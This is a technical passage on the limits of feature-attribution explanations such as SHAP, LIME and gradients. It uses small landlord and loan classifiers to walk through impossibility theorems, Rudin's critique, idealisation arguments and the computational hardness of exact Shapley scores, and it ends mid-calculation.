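A classifier with ten yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so a table with 1,024 rows describes it completely. If the outputs are also yes or no, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. An attribution for one input has ten scores. If each score is a whole number of percentage points from −100 to 100, there are 201¹⁰ possible attributions, or about 2⁷⁷. On average, more than 2⁹⁴⁶ classifiers must therefore share each attribution for that input.

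Classifiers that share an attribution can behave very differently. The landlord's tool accepts people who have both a job and a clean rental record. Suppose a second landlord's tool accepts people who have either. With Shapley values and the reference (0,0), a person who has both gets a score of 1/2 for the job and 1/2 for the rental record under each tool. If this person lost the job, the first tool would reject them but the second would not.

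The Shapley value averages a feature's effects, which hides how they vary. With ten features, all different from the reference, the score for one feature averages 512 differences in output, one for each combination of the other nine. In the landlord's tool, the job changes the output by 0 without a clean record and by 1 with one, so its score of 1/2 matches neither change.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) pictures the possible inputs as the corners of a cube. A linear function has too few adjustable numbers (eleven for ten features, counting the constant) to match the classifier at every corner, so each method can fit well only in some places. DeepLIFT uses the edges next to the explained case, SHAP averages over all the edges, and LIME gives nearby corners more weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues see no reason to prefer any of these choices in advance.

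Compression does not always lose information. If the classifier is a weighted sum, eleven numbers reproduce all 1,024 outputs. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the classifier must differ from it on some inputs. If the explanation matched everywhere, it would provide a program shorter than the classifier's shortest program, which is impossible. However, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a lender can't use the theorem to determine whether its own model has a short exact description. Rao also shows that an explanation restricted to one region can be much simpler than one for the whole model and still be accurate there, which favors local methods.

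Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit that also covers systems with random outputs, such as language models. Apart from some small terms, their inequality is

model's average surprise at the right answer + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer given the input

A good model has low surprise, so a completely faithful explanation must be long if the right answers are complex. This constrains systems that write essays or draw pictures, but not a loan classifier, because "yes" and "no" both have very short descriptions, so the right-hand side never exceeds a small constant. The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations, so it sets no minimum length for nearly faithful ones. Suzuki and Wang conclude that designers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

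### The additive form

The landlord's tool has only four possible inputs, and an additive function still cannot reproduce it. Such a function has the form

g(job, record) = c + u(job) + w(record)

where u and w can be any functions at all. Add up its values at opposite corners of the square of inputs:

g(0,0) + g(1,1) = 2c + u(0) + u(1) + w(0) + w(1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0)

For any additive function g, the two diagonals have the same sum. The landlord's tool has diagonal sums of 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 0 = 0. If g is within e of the tool at every corner, its first diagonal sums to at least 1 − 2e and its second to at most 2e. Since g's two sums are equal, 1 − 2e ≤ 2e, so e is at least 1/4. Every additive function therefore differs from the tool by at least 1/4 at some corner.

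LIME's equal-weight surrogate, which is off by exactly 1/4 at every corner, therefore has the smallest possible worst error. It also gets all four decisions right with a cut-off of 1/2, because it gives 3/4 to people with both features and 1/4 or less to everyone else. But it implies that losing the job would lower the output by 1/2, when the actual drop would be 1, so a surrogate can agree with a classifier on every decision and still be wrong about what a feature does.

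The bound is a simple case of a formula that Diliberto and Straus published in 1951. *A note on the approximation by a sum of two algebras* (2024) reports that Ofman proved it independently. The formula gives the smallest possible error when a sum of one-variable functions approximates a function of two variables. It uses closed paths whose steps alternate between moving parallel to one axis and the other. For each path, one alternately adds and subtracts the function's values at successive corners, then divides by the number of corners. The largest result, ignoring the sign, is the error. Here the square gives (1 − 0 + 0 − 0)/4 = 1/4. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) notes that the formula is usually hard to evaluate because it ranges over all such paths.

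The additive form is a separate problem from compression, because a single number, a weight of 1 on the product job × record, reproduces the landlord's tool exactly. But ten features have 45 pairs, and a formula that can reproduce any classifier on ten yes-or-no features needs 1,024 terms, as many as the table has rows.

Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from psychology. A creature with six legs and four wings is probably a bee. With three wings it is still probably a bee, but with two it may be a fly. A curved function of the number of wings could handle that. But a spider must have both eight legs and no wings, and as with the landlord's rule, no choice of separate contributions for legs and wings captures this.

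### Estimation

With 1,000 reference cases and a million runs of the classifier a second, exact marginal Shapley scores for one applicant would take about a second with ten features, 12 days with thirty and 35 years with forty, unless the model allows a shortcut such as TreeSHAP. Sampling is faster but introduces random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Error bars on an attribution chart normally describe only this random error. If LIME drew a million samples from the landlord's tool, its scores would barely change from run to run, but its surrogate would still miss by at least 1/4. Very narrow error bars could therefore make the chart more misleading.

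More computing cannot improve the estimate when the conditional rule has hardly any matching people to average over. The lender would need more data or an assumption about how the features are related.

### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the classifier everywhere would equal the classifier, and nobody would need the original. Rao's theorem formalizes this premise.

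Rudin's argument applies to surrogates that stand in for the whole classifier, but a statement can be much simpler than a classifier and still be exactly true of it. For example, anyone who can run the model can confirm the statement "With an income of £30,000 and everything else unchanged, the estimate would be 20 per cent". A Shapley score computed in full is also exactly right as an average, but a reader who takes it for the effect of losing the feature is mistaken. Rudin suggests calling these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which seems to me the most convincing part of her argument.

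Rudin also argues that an explanation model which agrees with the classifier 90 per cent of the time is untrustworthy, because a tenth of its explanations are wrong. But people sensibly rely on many instruments with worse error rates. The greater danger is that the errors cluster. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 9,000 of 10,000 applications, and 800 of the 1,000 disagreements fall among the 2,000 refusals. For 40 per cent of refused applicants, the surrogate used to explain the refusal would have approved the application. SHAP avoids this mismatch because its scores, added to the average output on the reference data, always equal the classifier's output for the case being explained. Because this match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the individual scores are right.

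A surrogate can also match the classifier's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and claimed that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS does not use race as an input, KernelSHAP with the marginal rule would not attribute the scores to race, because changing an unused feature cannot change the output.

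Another of Rudin's examples is harder to answer. For a single picture, maps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier looked essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Even if both maps were accurate, they didn't show what the network did with those pixels.

Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions. The proposal is strong where a readable model is as accurate as a black box, which Rudin thinks is common for tables of meaningful features. Three if-then rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 2 per cent of forms with two. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms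 differed by at most 1 per cent in performance, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. The proposal is weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define, and it does not help an applicant whose lender already uses a black box.

### Explanations as idealisations

Many scientific models are useful even though they contain false assumptions. The ideal gas law, for example, treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) reports that the philosopher Will Fleisher has defended attribution methods on the same grounds. He argues that they simplify the classifier, mark which features make a difference, and focus on one causal pattern among many.

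The ideal gas law is a counterexample to the claim that a false model cannot explain anything, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution chart is a good explanation. The law works at low pressure and high temperature because interactions between particles hardly matter there. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms and seeing that they are tiny. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use a different equation.

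An additive surrogate assumes that features do not interact, just as the ideal gas law assumes that particles do not. This leaves out nothing in the loan model, where the features do not interact, but it leaves out the whole rule in the landlord's tool, which depends only on the product of job and record. The correction term is easy to check here too. When the surrogate can include job × record, the product gets a weight of 1 and the separate features get 0.

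Sullivan agrees that an explanation can't be dismissed just because it contains falsehoods, but finds that LIME and SHAP often risk failing as idealisations. One example of failure in the paper is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing, the modellers limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the limit. Feature attribution also divides responsibility, in this case for a prediction among its features, so a distortion that changes the shares is serious even when the total is correct.

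Sullivan proposes several tests of whether an explanation distorts only details that make no difference to the classifier's decision. The "map" test checks whether the explanation model gives the same output as the classifier for every input. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best method reached only about 85 per cent agreement. The "elimination" test removes the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same. A weaker version of either test requires success only with some minimum probability.

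Both tests have limitations. The equal-weight surrogate for the landlord's tool passes the map test if only decisions are compared, yet it halves the effect of losing the job. The result of the elimination test depends on how a feature is removed. Against the reference (1,0), the job scores 0. Replacing it with its reference value of 1 leaves the person employed and accepted, while replacing it with 0 reverses the decision.

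Sullivan argues that an idealisation that works for describing a classifier may fail for advising an applicant on how to get a loan. If the classifier ignores the fact that income and debt tend to move together, a description of the classifier can leave it out. But advice to the applicant has to take the connection into account, because the applicant has to act on that advice in the real world.

One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. The example of the two landlords shows how this could help. For a person with both features, the Shapley scores are 1/2 and 1/2 under either rule. Removing one feature at a time gives 1 and 1 if the landlord requires both, and 0 and 0 if either is enough. Identifying the rule takes both sets of scores. Sullivan warns that this remedy requires a way to combine conflicting results,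 and that several explanations at once can confuse people. It may therefore suit engineers and auditors better than applicants.

### Where the approximation holds

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare attribution methods to scientific models, but draw a more cautious conclusion. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know where it fails. Someone who is given a local approximation without being told its limits may apply it where it is badly wrong.

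LIME's surrogates for the landlord's tool show the trade-off. The local surrogate is the one described earlier in which each missing feature multiplies a case's weight by 1/4.

| Person | Tool's output | Equal-weight surrogate | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and clean record | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Only one of them | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.64 |

The local surrogate is better for the explained person and for people who differ from that person in one feature, but much worse for people who have neither feature. A chart with only its two scores, 0.8 and 0.8, does not show this.

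Mittelstadt and colleagues think approximate models can serve experts who know where they fail, but doubt their value to the people a decision affects. They see more promise in counterfactual explanations, which software can compute exactly. Sullivan objects that counterfactuals idealise too, because someone must choose a few alternatives from many. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a firm could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to organisational priorities and human biases as well as technical limits.

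### Tests that an explanation could fail

If attributions are like scientific models, they should face similar tests. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo holds that a claim gains support by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Checking that the scores add up to the right total is not a severe test, because different scores can have the same total. On the uneven data used earlier, the landlord's two features received four different pairs of scores, from 3/8 and 3/8 to 0 and 3/4, and every pair summed to 3/4. Checking whether a chart looks sensible is not a severe test either, because a wrong chart can look sensible.

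A stricter test compares the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's outputs on new inputs. Attribution charts rarely include the error rate from this test, although classifiers are unusually easy to experiment on.

The test also needs few evaluations. If a surrogate is off by more than an agreed tolerance on 5 per cent of the inputs in its stated range, 59 random inputs from that range will reveal at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. SHAP uses 2,060 evaluations by default for the loan applicant, so the test would add less than 3 per cent to that number. Someone has to choose the range and the tolerance, and those choices depend on what the reader will use the scores for.

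An idealised attribution is acceptable if its provider states the question it answers, the reference it compares against and the range of inputs it covers, shows that the omitted interactions are small within that range, and reports how closely the surrogate matched the model on new inputs. The loan chart would pass because the lender's model is a weighted sum, which has no interactions. The landlord's chart would fail because removing the job lowers the output by 1, not 1/2. The landlord could instead tell applicants that they need both a job and a clean record.

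## What has been proved about the information in an attribution

An attribution method can give the same scores to an applicant's job and clean record whether the landlord requires both or accepts either. Since 2022, researchers have proved that such coincidences are unavoidable for large families of methods and models. They have also shown what a reader must already know about a model before its scores can rule anything out.

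### Accurate in one neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods all fit a weighted sum to the classifier near the case being explained. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the sum has to match.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the sum has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts | Slopes |
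| SmoothGrad | Larger random shifts | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Larger random shifts | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from an all-zeros reference | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Points at the very end of that line | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, with more weight on versions that keep most of them | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
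| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Drop in output |

Two methods can therefore disagree about a case even though each has found the best weighted sum for its own set of altered inputs.

Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each surrogate in the class has a largest error over all possible inputs, and the smallest of these errors, d, measures how far the classifier is from the class. The theorem is that, however accurate a surrogate is around the case, its largest error is at least d in another neighbourhood of the same case.

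The first step of the proof is to find the input where the surrogate's error is largest. This error is at least d, because no surrogate has a maximum error below d. The second step is to draw a straight line from the explained case to that input and treat the line as a neighbourhood.

For the first landlord's tool and additive surrogates, d is 1/4. As the neighbourhood becomes very narrow, LIME's surrogate approaches −1 + job + record. This limit matches the tool for a person with both features or exactly one of them. For a person with neither, it gives −1 while the tool gives 0, an error of 1.

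The theorem assumes almost nothing about the model or the surrogate, which limits what it can show. The second neighbourhood may contain inputs that nobody would ask about, and a single bad point in it is enough for the result to hold. The theorem also establishes nothing when d is 0, as it is for the lender's weighted sum. In practice, nobody can call an explanation the best one without naming the neighbourhood.

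Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that returns the model's weights when the model is a weighted sum. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous features. Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's distance from the reference. Han and colleagues count that as a failure, but the product measures something else, namely how much the feature's distance from the reference changes the model's output. Dividing the lender's income bar by the applicant's shortfall in income recovers the weight.

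Another of their examples shows a real failure. A model has one input, x, and outputs sin(πx), and the attribution explains x = 1 against the reference 0. The output is 0 at both points, so a method that only switches the input between them gives it a score of 0. But the slope at x = 1 is −π, so a small increase in x lowers the output sharply.

### No better than guessing

The loan applicant might take the income bar of +4 to mean that earning £2,000 more would lower the estimated risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in PNAS), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether anyone can reliably draw such conclusions from the scores.

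They treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the estimate falls as income rises a little above £22,000, and the alternative that the estimate rises. A test is any rule that takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case across all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

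A person who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability t has a sensitivity of t and a specificity of 1 − t. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently rich class of models, every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such test comes with a guarantee that beats a coin.

Completeness has its usual meaning here, but linearity is a narrower condition than Shapley's axiom of the same name. It requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule have both properties.

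Two models of the loan applicant's risk are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose that the other five features add the same amounts in both models, and that the reference is a single applicant who earns £30,000. With those five features held at the explained applicant's values, the estimates are:

| Income | £20,000 | £22,000 | £24,000 | £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25% | 24% | 23% | 20% |
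| Second model | 23% | 24% | 25% | 20% |

Straight lines join the points. Any complete and linear method gives income a score of 24 − 20 = 4 points in both models, but a raise of £2,000 lowers the estimate by a point in the first model and increases it by a point in the second. Since the scores are the same, any test based on them must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, h, for both models. Its specificity can be at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which gives the inequality.

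The general proof works the same way for a reference with many people. It keeps the chosen behaviour near the case and adjusts the model's slope further away until the average over the reference has the required value. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score, so a feature can score zero when the model depends strongly on it near the case, or have a large score when the model does not depend on it there at all.

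The proof requires three conditions to make that adjustment. The feature must be continuous or at least take more than a few values, some of the reference must lie outside the neighbourhood, and the class of models must include functions with the chosen local shape and straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU neural networks meet the last condition because they compute functions made of straight pieces, but a class that contains only weighted sums does not. The theorem does not cover the conditional version of SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

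Liu and colleagues, for example, used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the trials' overall survival measure. Bilodeau and colleagues correctly object that a zero score does not justify this conclusion. However, the theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it requires continuous features and a trial either applies a rule or drops it.

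Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, because it shows that the scores can mislead about the immediate surroundings of the explained case. The theorem, from Han and colleagues, shows only that a surrogate fails in some neighbourhood, which might be far from anything the user cares about.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a reference. The gradient is −0.5 points per £1,000 in one of the two income models and +0.5 in the other, so it tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change, a test based on the gradient can distinguish perfectly between a model that hardly responds to a feature and one that responds clearly. However, their proposition fixes one distance for the whole class of models, while the distance in their proof depends on the model. No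 single distance works for every model unless something limits how fast the slope can change, because a model can be flat at exactly £22,000 and climb steeply from £22,001.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They give a guarantee for detecting whether the output depends on a feature, provided that the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1 per cent change in the output when the feature moves by up to 5 per cent. By their formula, five random evaluations detect such a change for one feature with a probability of 92 per cent, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for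 ten features.

### A quadratic example

The impossibility theorem needs a rich class of models, but the sign of a score can mislead in a family with only one adjustable number. Take the models

f(x) = ax² − x

and explain the output at x = 1. Let the reference be √0.75 or −√0.75 with equal chance, so that x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The output at x = 1 is a − 1 and the average output on the reference is 0.75a. By completeness, the only feature gets the score

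(a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. When a = 1, the score is −0.75 and the slope is +1. The negative score is correct as a comparison, because the output is 0 and the average on the reference is 0.75. But raising x to 1.1 increases the output to 0.11.

The score and the slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 per cent of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution. The score is negative for every a below 4, which covers practically all draws, so someone who relies on its sign will almost always answer "the output falls". Someone who always gave that answer without looking at the score would be wrong about equally often.

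The size of the score is much more useful than its sign. Since the score is 0.25a − 1, the slope equals 8 × score + 7. A reader who knows the reference and knows that the model has the form ax² − x can work out the slope exactly, but without knowing the form, there is no way to choose this formula over any other.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for models of the form axⁿ − x. If xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 on the reference, the signs disagree between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. Their calculation also assumes that x averages 0 on the reference, which the proposition does not list as a condition. This assumption makes a large difference. With a single reference of 0.8, x² is 0.64, which is within the stated range, but the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs disagree only when a is between 0.5 and about 0.56, or 2 per cent of the time. When the reference is close to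 the case, the score becomes an estimate of the local slope.

### What the reader already knows

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define an informative explanation relative to the reader's background knowledge. The reader starts with a set of models that the classifier could be, such as all decision trees. Learning the output for one case rules out every model that gives a different output there, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of cases, it rules out some pattern of outputs that was still possible after the reader learned the output.

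For the landlord's tool, a reader can go through the whole class by hand. There are 16 yes-or-no rules based on two yes-or-no features. Once the reader knows that the tool accepts a person with both a job and a clean record, eight rules remain. Their Shapley scores for this person, with a uniform reference, are:

| Who else the tool accepts | Job's score | Record's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3/8 | 3/8 |
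| People with neither | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| People with only a job | 1/2 | 0 |
| People with only a clean record | 0 | 1/2 |
| People with only a job and people with neither | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| People with only a clean record and people with neither | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| People with exactly one of the two | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Everybody | 0 | 0 |

All eight pairs are different, so two numbers are enough to identify the rule. With the reference (0,0) there are only six different pairs, and the two landlords share one of them. The reader can learn this much from the scores because they already know that the tool uses only two yes-or-no features.

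Günther and colleagues prove that the information in an attribution disappears when the class of possible models is rich enough. They assume tabular data with continuous features and exactly computed explanations.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | A function whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate, or a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
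| SHAP with the marginal rule | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Some input with the opposite decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |
| The closest input with the opposite decision | (None of the classes above) | Any of the classes above |

If a model is known to be a weighted sum, its gradient and one output determine it completely. But suppose the model could also have ripples too small to notice. A ripple can give it any slope at the explained case without changing its outputs on a finite sample, so the gradient gives no information about those outputs.

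The argument for SHAP is less obvious because Shapley scores depend on outputs for inputs far from the explained case. With the marginal rule, they depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. When features are continuous, a random person almost never has exactly the same income as the applicant, or the same value of any other feature. A deep enough tree can therefore give a random sample of people any outputs without changing the applicant's scores, by using tiny leaves that avoid every input that matters to those scores.

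The same happens even if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, as long as each function can be a tree of any depth. SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution in such a model, but the scores concern one person and do not restrict the model's outputs for others.

A nearest counterfactual, the closest input with the opposite decision, does better because it gives information about a whole region. Every input closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. Günther and colleagues point out that the software in use loses this advantage because it searches for a close counterfactual but doesn't guarantee finding the closest.

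For the same rich classes, any finite number of gradients, SHAP scores or ordinary counterfactuals remains uninformative. This is a reason not to treat SHAP scores averaged over many cases as established knowledge about the whole model.

This standard is strict, though, because it counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of outputs, so by this standard a reader would learn nothing about the next applicant from a model's decisions on a million others. People still learn from such data, because a random sample supports conclusions about averages that are very probably true. The test of a surrogate on 59 random inputs relies on the same principle. Günther and colleagues leave arguments of this kind to future work.

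The proof for deep trees also depends on features being continuous. It does not carry over directly to the number of credit applications in the past year, because many applicants have made exactly three, the same number as the loan applicant.

The positive results need similar care, because "informative" is a weak requirement. The proof for trees of limited depth relies on a tree of depth K having at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a large enough sample has more cases than the tree has leaves. That takes about 64 cases at a depth of 6 and more than a billion at a depth of 30. Günther and colleagues accept that an informative explanation may still have no practical use. They mainly recommend giving the reader some facts about the model's complexity or stability along with the scores.

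### The cost of exact scores

These theorems concern exact scores, which may be impossible to compute in a reasonable time. *Verified SHAP* (2026) credits Van den Broeck and colleagues with proving that computing them is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy an arbitrary logical formula. The running time of every known method for that counting problem grows exponentially in the worst case.

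If a classifier has yes-or-no features and outputs and the reference is uniform, completeness means that its Shapley scores sum to the output minus the proportion of inputs it accepts. The first landlord's two scores sum to 3/4 for a person with an output of 1, so the tool accepts a quarter of all inputs. Anyone who could quickly compute exact scores for every such classifier could therefore also quickly count the inputs that each one accepts.

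*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) studies power indices, the family of rules from game theory that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. It shows that for SHAP and some other indices, computing the scores is about as hard as computing average outputs, while some indices may be easier to compute.

Counting is easy for a decision tree, because one can add up the proportions of inputs that reach the accepting leaves. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) work out which combinations of model, value function and reference allow a fast exact method. With a single reference or the marginal rule, exact scores can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and sums of trees, even for some references with correlated features. With the conditional rule and a finite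 data set as the reference, the problem is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case.

Exact Shapley scores are much easier to compute when the chart explains a boosted model's raw score than when it explains the refusal itself. The raw score is the sum of the trees' outputs, so each feature's Shapley score is the sum of its scores in the individual trees. Once the trees vote on a class, or the lender applies a cut-off, the output is no longer a sum, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing exact scores becomes intractable in the worst case. For neural networks, they find the problem hard even with a single reference, the simplest version of SHAP.

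Some networks of restricted shape are exceptions. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study models made of small, linked tables of numbers. When the tables form a chain, with one table for each feature, many parallel processors can compute exact scores in a time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the model's size. Decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models can take this form. The paper also covers binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals can only be −1 or +1. Computing exact scores for these takes polynomial time if the network's width is fixed, but remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. Useful networks tend to be wide, so the fixed-width result has limited use.

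Hardness proofs, like the impossibility theorems, concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that an NP-hard problem can still be solvable in practice. They report that leading solvers for one class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

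Users who can't compute exact scores can estimate or bound them. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) estimates scores for black-box models with too many features for exact computation. Its method, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part of the value function, which is half the difference between the value of a subset and the value of its complement. The remaining part cancels out of every Shapley score. *Verified SHAP* derives provable bounds on the exact scores of neural networks. Better computation cannot remove the limits set by the information theorems, however. Günther and colleagues note that if an exact explanation contains no information, an estimate of it contains none either.

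### Properties that conflict

An applicant who asks for recourse wants the scores to point towards a change that would reverse the decision. It also seems reasonable that two nearly identical applicants should receive nearly identical explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no attribution method can meet both requirements.

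The theorem concerns a user who can change the features by at most a distance δ and wants some improvement in the output, such as an increase of at least τ. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a reachable input that achieves this goal whenever one exists. It is robust if it changes continuously with the input. The theorem is that, for any nontrivial goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

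The function f(x) = x² is enough to illustrate the proof. Let δ = 2 and τ = 1. Moving right by 2 adds 4x + 4 to the output, which is at least τ if x is at least −0.75. Moving left by 2 adds 4 − 4x, which is at least τ if x is at most 0.75. The attribution must therefore be positive above 0.75, where only moving right works, and negative below −0.75, where only moving left works. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where the user could succeed by moving in either direction but the attribution indicates neither.

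The same difficulty can arise with a photograph. Fokkema and colleagues describe an automatic check that accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. But in one such example, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps that did not show how to change the picture.

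The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. Each refused applicant then has a single closest accepted input, which moves without jumps as the applicant's features change. The lender's weighted sum with a cut-off gives a convex region if the features can vary freely, but adding one squared feature to the sum can make the region non-convex.

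When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation. They also suggest returning several directions. This is the better solution for the photograph, since "make the background darker or lighter" is a complete answer and no single list of pixel scores can express it. The theorem is a stronger reason to avoid forcing all advice into one list of numbers than to avoid giving advice.

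A second conflict arises when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the computer program Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up. Suppose that income and monthly spending carry almost the same information. One training run produces a model that relies on income, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies on spending. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it cannot be stable. Averaging over many models can restore stability, but it leaves the two features tied, so the ranking is not complete.

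This matters to a researcher who wants to learn which features are important in general, or to a lender whose charts change after every retraining. An applicant facing one fixed model has less reason to worry, since a chart can accurately describe that model even if the chart for the next model would be different.

### From possible models to trained ones

Each impossibility proof constructs a model for which the explanation fails, but none shows that training would produce it. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the data or the learning algorithm might impose structure that makes the scores more reliable, so they also tested trained neural networks. In those tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly performed close to random guessing.

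The second income model, in which risk rises between £20,000 and £24,000 and then falls, looks odd, but a flexible model could learn such a bump from a few defaults among people who earned about £24,000. How often this happens depends on the amount of data, the type of model and how the lender trained it, so the frequency can't be derived from a theorem about all possible models.

A lender can also rule out some of the troublesome models in advance by requiring during training that a higher income never increases the estimated risk. This would exclude the second income model, but it would still allow one whose estimated risk stays at 24 per cent up to £24,000 and then falls to 20 per cent at £30,000. The income bar would still be +4. The applicant would know that earning £2,000 more could not raise the estimated risk, but not whether it would lower it.

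The applicant could conclude more if the lender guaranteed that the estimate never changes by more than 0.6 points per £1,000 of income. The estimate at £24,000 would then have to be at least 22.8 per cent, because it starts from 24 per cent at £22,000, and at most 23.6 per cent, because it must reach 20 per cent at £30,000. Together, the bar of +4, the reference and the guarantee prove that a raise of £2,000 would lower the estimate by between 0.4 and 1.2 points. If the limit were one point per £1,000, the estimate at £24,000 could be anywhere from 22 to 26 per cent, and the applicant would again not know whether the raise would help.

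## Small classifiers where the right answer is plain

Attribution scores can mislead even about a model with only four possible inputs. Researchers have built many such models to test definitions of importance. They write down every input and output, compute the scores exactly, and compare them with what is obvious from the list. Exact computation rules out sampling error, so a mismatch must come from the definition of the score or from how a reader interprets it.

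### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1,1). Whenever x₁ is 1 the output is 1, whatever x₂ is, so x₁ alone fixes the output.

If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4 when nothing is known. It is 1 when only x₁ is known, (3/2 + 1)/2 = 5/4 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. The exact Shapley scores are

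x₁: ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

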